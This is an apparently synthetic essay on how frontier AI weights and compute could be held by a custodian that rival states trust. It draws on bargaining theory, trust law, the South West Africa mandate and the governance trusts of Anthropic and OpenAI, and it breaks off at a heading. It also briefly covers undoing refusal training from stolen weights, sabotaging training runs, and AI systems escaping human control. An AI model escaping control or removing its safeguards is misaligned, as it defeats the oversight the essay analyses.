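# Designing custody of frontier AI systems that rival parties can rationally trust

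## When a rival has reason to trust a custodian

Custody is an arrangement in which one party, the custodian, holds an asset for others under agreed limits. The custodian may be a person, such as a trustee managing a family's money; an organisation, such as a central bank storing another country's gold; or a device, such as a safe that opens only when two people turn their keys. Parties use custody when someone has to hold the asset and none of them wants another to hold it alone.

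A company or government with sole use of frontier AI systems, the most capable in existence at a given time, might be able to outgrow, coerce or disarm everybody else. If it promises not to, its rivals, meaning the states and companies that its sole use would harm, have to judge how far to trust that promise. Placing the system with a custodian could make the promise more credible, provided the rivals have good reason to expect that nobody will take the system from the custodian and that nobody with access will use it outside the agreed limits.

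A custodian could hold an AI model's weights, the compute needed to train and run it, or cryptographic keys that unlock either. The weights are the very long list of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model. Compute means the chips and the data centres that house and power them. The custodian and whatever it holds are on some state's territory. Because that host state has courts, police and an army, it is both the custodian's protector and the party best placed to seize what it holds.

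### Holding, using and deciding

Ownership has separable parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* lists eleven, taken from the legal scholar A. M. Honoré's 1961 list. The right to possess gives exclusive physical control of a thing. The right to use lets its holder use the thing personally, and the right to manage lets its holder decide who else may use it and how.

Possession, use and control of an AI system can easily end up in different hands. A data-centre operator may have the weights on its disks but no permission to run them. Analysts in a ministry may query the model but have no say over what anyone else asks of it, while a board with no physical access to the machines may decide who can use it. A rival has to check what each party is able to do as well as what it is allowed to do, because an operator with readable weights and idle chips can run the model even if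 its contract forbids it.

Honoré's list also includes security, an owner's immunity from expropriation. That protection fails in a seizure, when an outsider takes control of the asset from its custodian by force, law or theft. In misuse, someone who already has access goes beyond the agreed limits. A defence against one can make the other easier. A bunker under a single trusted commander resists seizure fairly well but doesn't stop that commander from later misusing the system. Sharing control among officials from a dozen countries makes misuse harder, but it also means a thief has more people to bribe.

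### How a promise binds

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge about future action, which is credible if adversaries believe that the party making it will uphold it. Rational trust requires more than this belief, since people can believe false promises. The party must also have reason to keep its word when the time comes, or be unable to break it.

In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than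 the house is worth to him, and he need only show the seller the bet. But Schelling notes that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment that depends on a third party, such as a custodian, is only as firm as that party's refusal to sell a release.

The same logic applies to promises as well as threats. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Without it, a corporation would struggle to borrow money, because lenders want a borrower they can take to court.

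North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* uses the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two senses of credibility. A promise is credible in the motivational sense if the promiser will still want to keep it when the time comes, and in the imperative sense if the promiser cannot do otherwise, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Game theorists say people keep agreements when they gain more by keeping them than by defecting. North calls this answer more or less trivial. He thinks the hard question is how anybody creates those conditions.

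### Two conditions, with numbers

It still helps to write the trivial part down. Call the first requirement the keeping condition. A custodian keeps its word if

*chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breach*

and this has to be true in every future state of affairs that the promise covers: after an election, after a change of management, after the system has become far more powerful. The penalty counts only what others could still impose at that date. The same test applies to anyone else in a position to break the arrangement, including the custodian's engineers and the host state.

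The acceptance condition concerns the rival. It accepts custody if

*benefit from custody − (chance of breach × loss from breach) ≥ what it expects from its best alternative*

where the alternatives are racing to build its own system, sabotage and war. The chance of breach is mostly the rival's estimate of how likely the keeping condition is to fail. It never reaches zero, because people miscalculate and thieves get lucky.

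The figures in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. A custodian would gain 20 from breaking the agreement, but it faces a one-half chance of detection and a penalty of 60, so its expected penalty of 30 exceeds the gain. The rival gets a benefit of 10 from custody, would lose 100 from a breach, and puts the chance of breach at 5 per cent, so custody is worth 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5 to it. If it expects 0 from racing, −5 from sabotage and −40 from war, it accepts custody, and it would still accept if the chance of breach were as high as 10 per cent. Rational trust therefore does not need certainty, and a rival will accept more risk when its alternatives are worse. If war were its only alternative, this rival would accept a chance of breach of up to 50 per cent.

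Suppose the system improves until the gain from breach is 200, while everything else stays the same. The expected penalty is still 30, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 60. Deterring a breach at the old detection rate would take a penalty of 400, which the parties never agreed to. If the rival now puts the chance of breach at 90 per cent, custody is worth 10 − 90 = −80 to it, which is worse than war. A rival that foresees this will refuse custody today, while it can still race or sabotage.

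Patell and Guest, whose analysis is mostly about how states signal restraint, call this the power shift problem. A penalty that deters a party now may not deter it once the asset has made it much stronger. The invented figures probably make the custodian look more trustworthy than it would be. A party with a vastly better AI system may also be able to withstand sanctions, which would weaken the penalty when the temptation is greatest.

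### Distrust without bad intentions

None of this requires anyone to be malicious. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight openly. Both would accept an agreement to leave each other alone, but neither can commit to it without a sheriff to enforce it. Fearon points out that repeated dealing doesn't solve this problem as it does for merchants, because a gunslinger who is betrayed is dead and can't retaliate.

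His model of preventive war applies the thought to a shift in power. State A would win a war today with probability *p*₁ and, once it has grown stronger, with the higher probability *p*₂. War would cost state B an amount *c*, and both states discount each later period by a factor *δ* between zero and one. Since A cannot commit itself to modest demands after it has grown, B does better to attack at once whenever

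*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

or, roughly, whenever its expected decline is large compared with its costs of fighting. Both sides understand each other perfectly. What B fears is the peace it will have to accept later on. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, reaches a more general result: bargaining between fully informed parties breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that a peaceful deal would leave to share. Powell's earlier article *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces surprise attacks, and quarrels over things that themselves confer bargaining power, to the same cause. Fearon has an example of such a quarrel. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns doubted that Stalin would stop asking once he had them.

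Fearon and Powell both qualify this argument. Fearon thinks preventive motives made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by themselves. Powell admits that his condition requires a very large shift in power, and that states can often offset a shock by spending more on arms. Whether AI would cause shifts that large is unsettled. Patell and Guest consider a decisive advantage from AI speculative. They add that a rival that doubts AI would give such an advantage, or expects to catch up, needs less reassurance and for a shorter time.

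Fearon also argues that a rising state can remove its rival's reason to attack by reliably transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. The rising state may therefore gain by giving up some of that strength. Putting an AI system into custody would be such a transfer, as long as the state cannot take the system back.

### Costly, visible or impossible

There are three ways to satisfy the keeping condition, and Schelling's essay has an illustration of each.

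Parties can penalize breach, for example by exposing themselves to lawsuits or, as in the past, by exchanging hostages. The weakness, as in the worked example, is that someone has to set the size of the penalty before anyone knows how strong the temptation to breach will be. A government that promises low inflation faces a milder form of this problem.

The parties can make breaches visible. Much of what people promise is hard to observe, so Schelling advises tying the bargain to something observable, such as whether people carry weapons rather than whether they use them, even if that is not what anyone cares about. For AI, that might mean counting chips, since nobody can inspect intentions. Detecting a breach early is far more useful than detecting it late. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises work by the political scientists Debs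 and Monteiro, who find that if rivals can fully observe a military investment with a delayed return, they can deter it before it shifts the balance of power. War then requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. After the shift, there may be no one left who can act on a warning.

The parties can also make breach impossible. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. This is the only one of the three approaches that does not depend on outweighing the gain from breach, though a larger gain does justify more effort to get around the barrier. Ruining the island also deprives everyone of its other uses. A custodian for AI would need to block a system's harmful uses while preserving the rest.

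### How an AI system differs from gold or a warhead

Much of the practical experience with custody between distrustful parties involves physical objects, and AI systems behave differently in ways that affect both conditions.

Someone can copy a frontier AI system's weights without being noticed. An auditor who counts gold bars will find that one has been stolen, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat easy duplication as a fundamental fact about AI software, because it lets a developer spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances. For a custodian, easy duplication means that the worst breach may be the least likely to be detected, and that handing the system back afterwards does not undo the breach.

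However, unlike gold or a warhead, which are useful even in storage, a stolen model has to run on chips, which few companies can make and which take up space and draw power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that satellites would easily find undeclared data centres. Patell and Guest are less sure. They think that ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country, which is intrusive. The need for chips is still a custodian's biggest advantage, because it gives inspectors something physical to check.

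A holder can also alter the system. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo that training. An inspector who approves a model therefore knows fairly little about the version running a month later.

The system may also gain value quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace, in ten thousand copies. If the overall effect were only a tenfold speed-up, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a lead in AI can bring advantages in other technologies, and so rapidly alter the balance of power. The gain from breach might therefore rise tenfold before the parties could meet to renegotiate the penalty. Some of that gain would also be outside the custodian's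 control. Patell and Guest observe that a weapon invented with the system's help works without the system, and that the system might help to build a successor to which no promise applies. Terms that cover only the weights would not cover the weapon or the successor.

Finally, a frontier AI system may act by itself, unlike gold or a warhead. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that people will probably lose control of AI systems if they let them conduct AI research at full speed with no better safeguards than exist now. Others forecast differently, but a rival should still account for the possibility when deciding whether to trust a custodian. This is difficult because a system can escape human control without any human breach for a penalty to deter.

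### What rivals may do without trust

How good custody has to be depends on the value of a rival's alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the best-known account of one alternative, sabotage. They argue that a state which sees a rival heading for sole possession of a vastly superior AI will prefer sabotage to waiting, because the AI would endanger everyone if the rival lost control of it and would leave everyone else at the rival's mercy if it did not. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

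Their escalation ladder starts with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Above that are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and itself be open to sabotage by rivals.

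The reasoning has some precedent, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not do so. Estimates of how likely preventive conflict over AI is vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and other analysts near the bottom. Sabotage is also limited because weights can be copied, so destroying a data centre stops the work done there but does not affect copies kept elsewhere.

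If sabotage is as easy as the paper maintains, a rival has a tolerable alternative to custody and can hold out for strict terms. It can also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues propose verification and jointly held off-switches to stabilise the standoff. A custodian would have to make rivals at least as safe as they would be if they kept the ability to sabotage the system, and its data centres would be targets too.

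## Trust law, and the trust over South West Africa that no court could enforce

English judges began to enforce trusts in the late fourteenth century, so they have had six hundred years to work out how one person can safely hold property for another. An owner, the settlor, transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for beneficiaries. The trustee of a house can let it, repair it or sell it, and a buyer needs to deal only with the trustee, but the rent and the sale price are for the beneficiaries. According to *The Contractarian Basis of the Law of Trusts* (Langbein, 1995), the law treats the trustee as the new owner for the purpose of managing the property, but the terms of the trust deny the trustee the benefits of ownership.

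A bankrupt trustee's creditors cannot take property held in trust in Massachusetts, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 507. Personal obligations of trustee*, and most places that recognise trusts have a similar rule. Hansmann and Mattei (1998), in *Functions of Trust Law*, consider this partition of assets the main thing that trust law adds to contract law. A settlor and a trustee can agree on almost anything by contract, but they would struggle to bind every bank that might later lend the trustee money. A company that held AI chips in trust could therefore fail without its lenders taking the chips. The partition does not protect the chips from the host state, whose legislature can change the statute.

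The trustee also owes fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for another's benefit and not one's own. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute for American states, lists the main ones. The trustee must manage the property solely in the beneficiaries' interests (loyalty) and with reasonable care and skill (prudence), account for what happens to it, and keep the beneficiaries informed. If a trustee sells trust land to himself, a beneficiary can cancel the sale unless the beneficiary, a court or the terms of the trust approved it. The code also presumes a conflict of interest when the buyer is the trustee's spouse, sibling or lawyer.

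### Why an honest trustee must give up the profit

The strictness of the loyalty rule goes back to *Keech v. Sanford* (usually spelt *Sandford*), which the Lord Chancellor decided in 1726. A trustee held a lease on a market's profits on behalf of a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because the lease covered only profits, which left him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and he would have had to rely on a promise that a child could not legally make. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

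No one seems to have lost anything, since the trustee had tried to get the lease for the child and the landlord had refused. The Lord Chancellor did not accuse the trustee of fraud, and he conceded that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He still ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and the profits he had made since the renewal.

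He reasoned that if a trustee could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, few leases would ever be renewed for beneficiaries. The trustee conducts the negotiation and can easily arrange to fail. A court has trouble observing how hard a trustee tried, but it can see who ended up with the lease. The rule matches Schelling's advice to tie a bargain to something observable, though it makes some honest trustees give up deals that would have hurt nobody.

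New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied a similar standard to business partners in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in Manhattan. Morton Meinhard, a wool merchant, put up half the money for a share of the profits, and Salmon alone managed the building. In January 1922, with less than four months left on the lease, the owner offered Salmon a far bigger one, which also covered the neighbouring lots and could last eighty years. Salmon took it through a company he controlled and told Meinhard nothing until the deal was done.

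Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held Salmon to "not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". He accepted that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith, but held that he owed Meinhard the chance to compete for the new lease. Salmon's sole control made this duty stronger, because Meinhard had no other way to hear of the offer. The operator of an AI system would be in much the same position, since it would usually be the first to learn of the system's new capabilities.

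Judge Andrews dissented. He agreed that a trustee in the strict sense can never take the renewal, whatever his motives, but thought that in a dispute between business partners a court should ask whether the conduct was fair. Rivals who want the strict rule should therefore not assume that an ordinary commercial agreement will provide it.

### What a court can take back

The remedy in *Keech* was an account of profits, which requires the trustee to reveal what he made and pay it over. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), three former directors who had diverted a business opportunity to themselves argued that they should not have to repay profits they could have made without any breach of duty. All seven justices dismissed their appeal. Lord Briggs, for the majority, reasoned that the rule exists to deter disloyalty and does so because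 the obligation to pay is inevitable. According to the law firm Collas Crill's *Rukhadze judgment a timely reminder of fiduciary duties and the 'profit rule'* (2025), the directors made a net profit of $179 million and had to pay back $134 million, after an allowance for their work and skill.

To apply the keeping condition, let *G* be the gain from breach and *d* the chance of detection. A court that takes back exactly the gain imposes an expected penalty of *dG*, which is less than *G* unless detection is certain. A trustee with an even chance of being caught still keeps half the gain on average. To deter him, the court would have to take *G*/*d*, here twice the gain. Trustees also face other penalties, such as legal costs and a ruined reputation, but the duty to keep accounts matters so much because it makes breaches easier to detect.

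An account of profits has a great advantage over a fixed penalty because it takes whatever the custodian gained, so nobody has to predict how valuable the system will become. When the gain in the worked example rose to 200, the expected penalty stayed at 30. Under an account of profits, with the same chance of detection, the expected penalty would have been 100. That is still not enough to deter the breach, and the power shift problem remains, since the court may be unable to collect.

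Tracing deals with property that has changed form. If a trustee sells trust shares and buys a flat with the money, the beneficiaries can claim the flat, including any rise in its value. They can usually recover property from someone who received it as a gift or knew of the breach of trust, but not from a buyer who paid for it in good faith. Tracing relies on a record of each exchange, such as a bank transfer or an entry in a land register, but the theft of a copy of a model's weights may leave no such record.

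Finally, a court can remove a trustee for a serious breach and appoint a successor. Rivals would care about this remedy most, because it ends the trustee's access rather than only making the trustee pay for abusing it. Removal works in an ordinary trust because banks and land registries act on the court's order, and because a trustee who defies it can go to prison.

### Who sues when there is no beneficiary

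If a custodian held an AI system for a purpose, such as preventing anyone from gaining sole use of it, rather than for any particular person, the arrangement would be a purpose trust. English courts have long refused to uphold most purpose trusts, reasoning that without a beneficiary nobody could ask a court to enforce them. Charitable trusts are the main exception, because a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue to enforce them. The Uniform Trust Code adds some modest exceptions, including trusts to look after an animal or maintain a cemetery plot.

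Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, allows much more. Section 3556 of its trust law, which the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* revised in 2025, makes a trust valid for any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. The section also provides for an enforcer, who acts as the claimant such a trust would otherwise lack. The trust's terms can name an enforcer, and if nobody is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's trust disputes, can appoint one. Anyone who accepts the post submits to Delaware's jurisdiction. The AI company Anthropic has given a purpose trust power over its board.

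How much protection this gives depends on the terms the founder writes. By default, the enforcer is a fiduciary, and anyone with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. But the founder can exclude both rules and give the enforcer exclusive standing. A founder could then name a friend as enforcer, and nobody else could sue. A rival should want to choose its own enforcer, or at least keep the right to petition the court. A competing company that the trust was meant to protect would probably have a sufficient interest to petition, but it is harder to guess how the court would treat a foreign government.

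Suppose two rivals each name an enforcer. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that two people who share a fiduciary role must now act unanimously, while three or more can act by majority, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. That probably means each enforcer could stop the other from suing, which would defeat the purpose of having two, so the drafters would need to let either enforcer sue alone. They would still want changes to the trust to require both enforcers' agreement. The default helps here, because a trust with no beneficiaries can be amended by consent only if every serving enforcer agrees.

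The legislature does not need such an agreement. The 2025 act applies to trusts "whenever created", and according to Plural Policy's *HB 103* (2025), no member of either chamber voted against it. The changes were harmless, even helpful, but a host state that can improve an existing trust by statute can also weaken it that way.

### A state as trustee

After the First World War, the victors took Germany's colonies and placed them under mandates from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The League's Covenant described the well-being of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilization". South Africa became the Mandatory, in effect the trustee, for South West Africa (now Namibia). The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966) lists among its duties promoting the inhabitants' well-being, building no military bases and reporting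 every year to the League's Council. South Africa could not change the mandate's terms without the Council's consent.

On paper this was quite a good trust, with a duty of loyalty, a duty to account and a supervisor. But the Council normally needed unanimity to decide, and the Mandatory had a vote on matters affecting its own mandate, so the trustee could veto its supervisor's decisions. The inhabitants, who were the beneficiaries, could not sue, because only states could bring cases before the international court.

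The League dissolved in 1946. South Africa asked the UN for permission to annex the territory, and the General Assembly refused. South Africa then declined to put the territory under the trusteeship system that the UN had set up to replace the mandates. It sent the UN one annual report and then stopped. In 1950 the International Court of Justice, at the Assembly's request, gave an advisory opinion that the mandate had survived the League and that the UN had inherited supervision of it. The Court found that South Africa had to go on reporting and could not change the territory's status alone, though it had no legal duty to accept UN trusteeship. The opinion was not binding, and South Africa sent no more reports and extended apartheid, its system of racial segregation, to the territory.

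In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, two former members of the League, sought a binding judgment against South Africa under a clause of the mandate that let League members take disputes to court. The Court accepted jurisdiction in 1962. In July 1966 a slightly different bench split seven to seven, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, decided the case for South Africa with his casting vote. The Court held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the matter, so it did not rule on apartheid, or even on whether the mandate was still in force.

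The majority distinguished between two kinds of clause in the mandates. Some gave League members rights of their own. For example, South Africa had promised to admit their missionaries, and a member could sue if its missionaries were turned away. The clauses on how South Africa treated the inhabitants created duties to the League alone, and a single member could act on them only through the League's bodies. Section 3556 is somewhat similar in that it requires an interest beyond that of the general public.

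Ethiopia and Liberia answered that they needed a right to sue because the Council could not overrule South Africa and advisory opinions did not bind it. Unless individual members could sue, a Mandatory could ignore its mandate at will. The majority replied that most international obligations had always been unenforceable by legal process. It also found that international law did not recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. The majority acknowledged that this might leave nobody entitled to demand that South Africa keep its promises, but held that the court had to accept any such result, because inventing a right to avoid it would be legislation.

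Mbanefo, in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Louis Mbanefo*, argued that a general interest in seeing such a treaty properly carried out was a sufficient basis for a claim. Forster (1966), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Forster*, thought that the essence of the mandate required the Court to examine the complaints. At a meeting of the Asian-African legal body AALCO, a Pakistani delegate called it shocking that the Court had dismissed such a case on a technicality. But the majority made one point that is harder to reject, which is that a Mandatory caught between the differing views of some fifty states, each able to sue, would have been in an impossible position. An AI custodian could end up in the same position if every rival could halt its work with a lawsuit.

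### Dismissing a trustee who will not leave

In October 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate by 114 votes to 2, and the following year it created a council to govern the territory. South Africa would not let the council in. The Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal in 1970 and asked the International Court of Justice what the legal consequences were. In its advisory opinion of 1971, the Court found by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw at once. It also found, by eleven to four, that UN members must not treat the occupation as lawful. It reasoned that the mandate was an agreement that the UN could end after a serious breach, much as a state may end a treaty.

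The opinion divided South African lawyers. In *South West Africa And The International Court* (Grosskopf and Dugard, 2023), Dugard defends the majority's approach as legitimate, if fairly new, while Grosskopf strongly disagrees. The underlying question is whether a state that submits to the Court can expect a judicial or a political approach. Rivals choosing a court for an AI trust would face the same problem, because the host state must think the judges impartial enough to obey, and the other rivals must expect the judges to rule on more than who has standing.

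South Africa stayed for almost nineteen more years. It fought a guerrilla war against SWAPO, the main independence movement, and became involved in the civil war in neighbouring Angola, where Cuban troops were supporting the government. In December 1988 it agreed to leave, in a settlement that also required the Cuban troops to go home. The UN supervised elections in 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990. The court opinions may have strengthened South Africa's opponents, but war and diplomacy seem to have done far more to make it leave.

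The separation of title from benefit survived better than any other part of the trust, since South Africa never obtained international acceptance for annexation and the territory became an independent country. The legal opinions probably helped, because other governments could act on them simply by withholding recognition. The duty to account failed first, as soon as South Africa stopped writing reports. No court gave a binding judgment on whether South Africa had breached its duty of loyalty. South Africa was legally removed as trustee, but its officials and soldiers remained in the territory.

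In 1974 the UN's council for the territory decreed that anyone who exported Namibian minerals without its consent could forfeit them, and that it would hold whatever it recovered in trust for the Namibian people. This was close to what a court of equity would have ordered to recover profits. But the council had no officers at the ports, and Western buyers went on importing Namibian uranium.

A judgment for Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966 might not have changed much. It would have bound South Africa, but if South Africa had defied it, enforcement would have been up to the Security Council. Britain, France and the United States could veto measures against South Africa there, and repeatedly did in the 1970s and 1980s. Giving the right party standing solves only part of the problem when the court has no force of its own to use against an armed trustee.

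### Loyalty as a contract and loyalty as a moral duty

Langbein argues that "trusts are contracts". He treats the duties of loyalty and prudence as default terms that reflect what the parties probably meant and apply unless they write something else. The Uniform Trust Code mostly supports this view. It lets the terms of a trust override nearly all of a trustee's duties, but not certain duties to inform the beneficiaries, or the duty to act in good faith, for the trust's purposes and for the beneficiaries' benefit.

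Hansmann and Mattei's point about creditors shows that contract does not explain everything about trusts. *Trust Law as Fiduciary Governance Plus Asset Partitioning* (Sitkoff, 2013) combines the contract and property accounts by treating a trust as a kind of organisation, with contractarian rules for its managers and property rules that keep its assets separate.

Others see loyalty as a distinct moral duty. In an article excerpted in Delaware Litigation's *Meinhard v. Salmon* (2007), the legal scholar Lawrence Mitchell traces Cardozo's "punctilio" to Renaissance ideas of chivalry and honour. If loyalty is a matter of honour, a trustee who calculates whether they would gain from a breach has already gone wrong. *Rukhadze* revived part of this dispute. Lord Briggs treated handing over profits as a duty inherent in being a fiduciary, while Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows regarded it as a remedy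 for a wrong. Stevens, an Oxford legal scholar who doubts that deterrence is the basis of the profit rule, asked what Lord Briggs would want the rule to be if someone proved that it had no effect on fiduciaries' behaviour. Someone who thinks loyalty is owed for its own sake could still keep the rule.

The contractarian view is attractive for a custodian between rivals because the custodian need not care about either side's wider interests, only about the terms they signed, and enemies sign agreements fairly often. The difficulty is what the terms leave out. A judge who fills a gap by asking what the parties probably understood will find no answer if they understood different things, and an AI system may gain abilities that neither had imagined when they signed. Rivals who take this view should agree in advance on how to handle unforeseen cases. For example, they could require the custodian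 to suspend the disputed use until both agree.

A moral duty would cover cases nobody foresaw, and it may be the only restraint on a custodian who is sure of not being caught. But nobody can owe undivided loyalty to two parties who want opposite things. According to the Uniform Trust Code's commentary, the trustee of a charity owes loyalty to the charity's purposes. An AI custodian could avoid the conflict in the same way, by being loyal to a purpose that both rivals accept, such as denying either of them sole use of the system.

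An outsider would have to be able to check whether the custodian was serving its purpose. South Africa was charged with promoting the well-being of the territory's inhabitants, and it defended apartheid before the Court as a policy that served them. A custodian charged with using AI "for the benefit of humanity" would have at least as much room to defend its conduct. It would have much less if it were instead forbidden to run any model without both rivals' approval.

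## Trustees over AI companies: Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading AI developers have each given a separate body power over their directors, and both bodies have broad purposes that are hard to check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help it develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a similar mission, controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

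Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter.

The trust and the foundation can each choose and dismiss directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, who directs the staff with access to the models. Neither body holds model weights or chips. Of the rights on Honoré's list, they have part of the right to manage, while the company keeps possession and use. A rival needs to know how reliably a decision by the trust or foundation reaches the staff, and who can overrule it on the way.

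### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the design, which they helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. Five trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, whose main right is to elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

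Anthropic picked the first trustees. Serving trustees now choose new ones, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and presumes that the notice gives the trust's directors a chance to prevent it. This may be the most useful term in the structure for a rival, because it directly concerns who holds a model.

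Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group that advises the US government on national security. Shah is the only one left of the five trustees the company chose. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a trustee by October. One-year terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but also one who has become awkward.

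Critics object that insiders chose the people meant to watch them. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in it might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic answers that the trustees are financially disinterested, which is a good answer to concerns about profits. A foreign government would worry more about the trustees' ties to the United States, since three of the four have worked for or advised US public officials.

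Even the trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda". In May one of those directors resigned, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. By loops's count, the trust had then appointed three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could apparently have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, and a rival that relied on them would want to know why they had not.

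### Votes for the founders, the staff and the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
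|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

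The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 847 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, after which the seven would together own about 2 per cent of the company and still hold 50.1 per cent of the general votes. Issuing more shares does not dilute their share of the votes.

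If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* An outside buyer who wanted to replace most of them would then normally have to wait through two annual elections, even without the trust.

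All this protects the company fairly well from a takeover by investors. Nobody can gain control of Claude by buying up Anthropic's shares, and investors who want faster profits cannot vote out the board. Anthropic justifies the founders' share by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But a rival mostly fears what the founders themselves might do with the models, and the trust is supposed to be the check on that.

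The trustees cannot give the company orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A trustee who thought a new model too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors to stop the release, or replace them. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. A Wall Street Journal article, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes a stronger trust that can block important decisions. That may only mean that the trust's directors, who hear of major transactions in advance, can vote against them.

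### Who can overrule the trust

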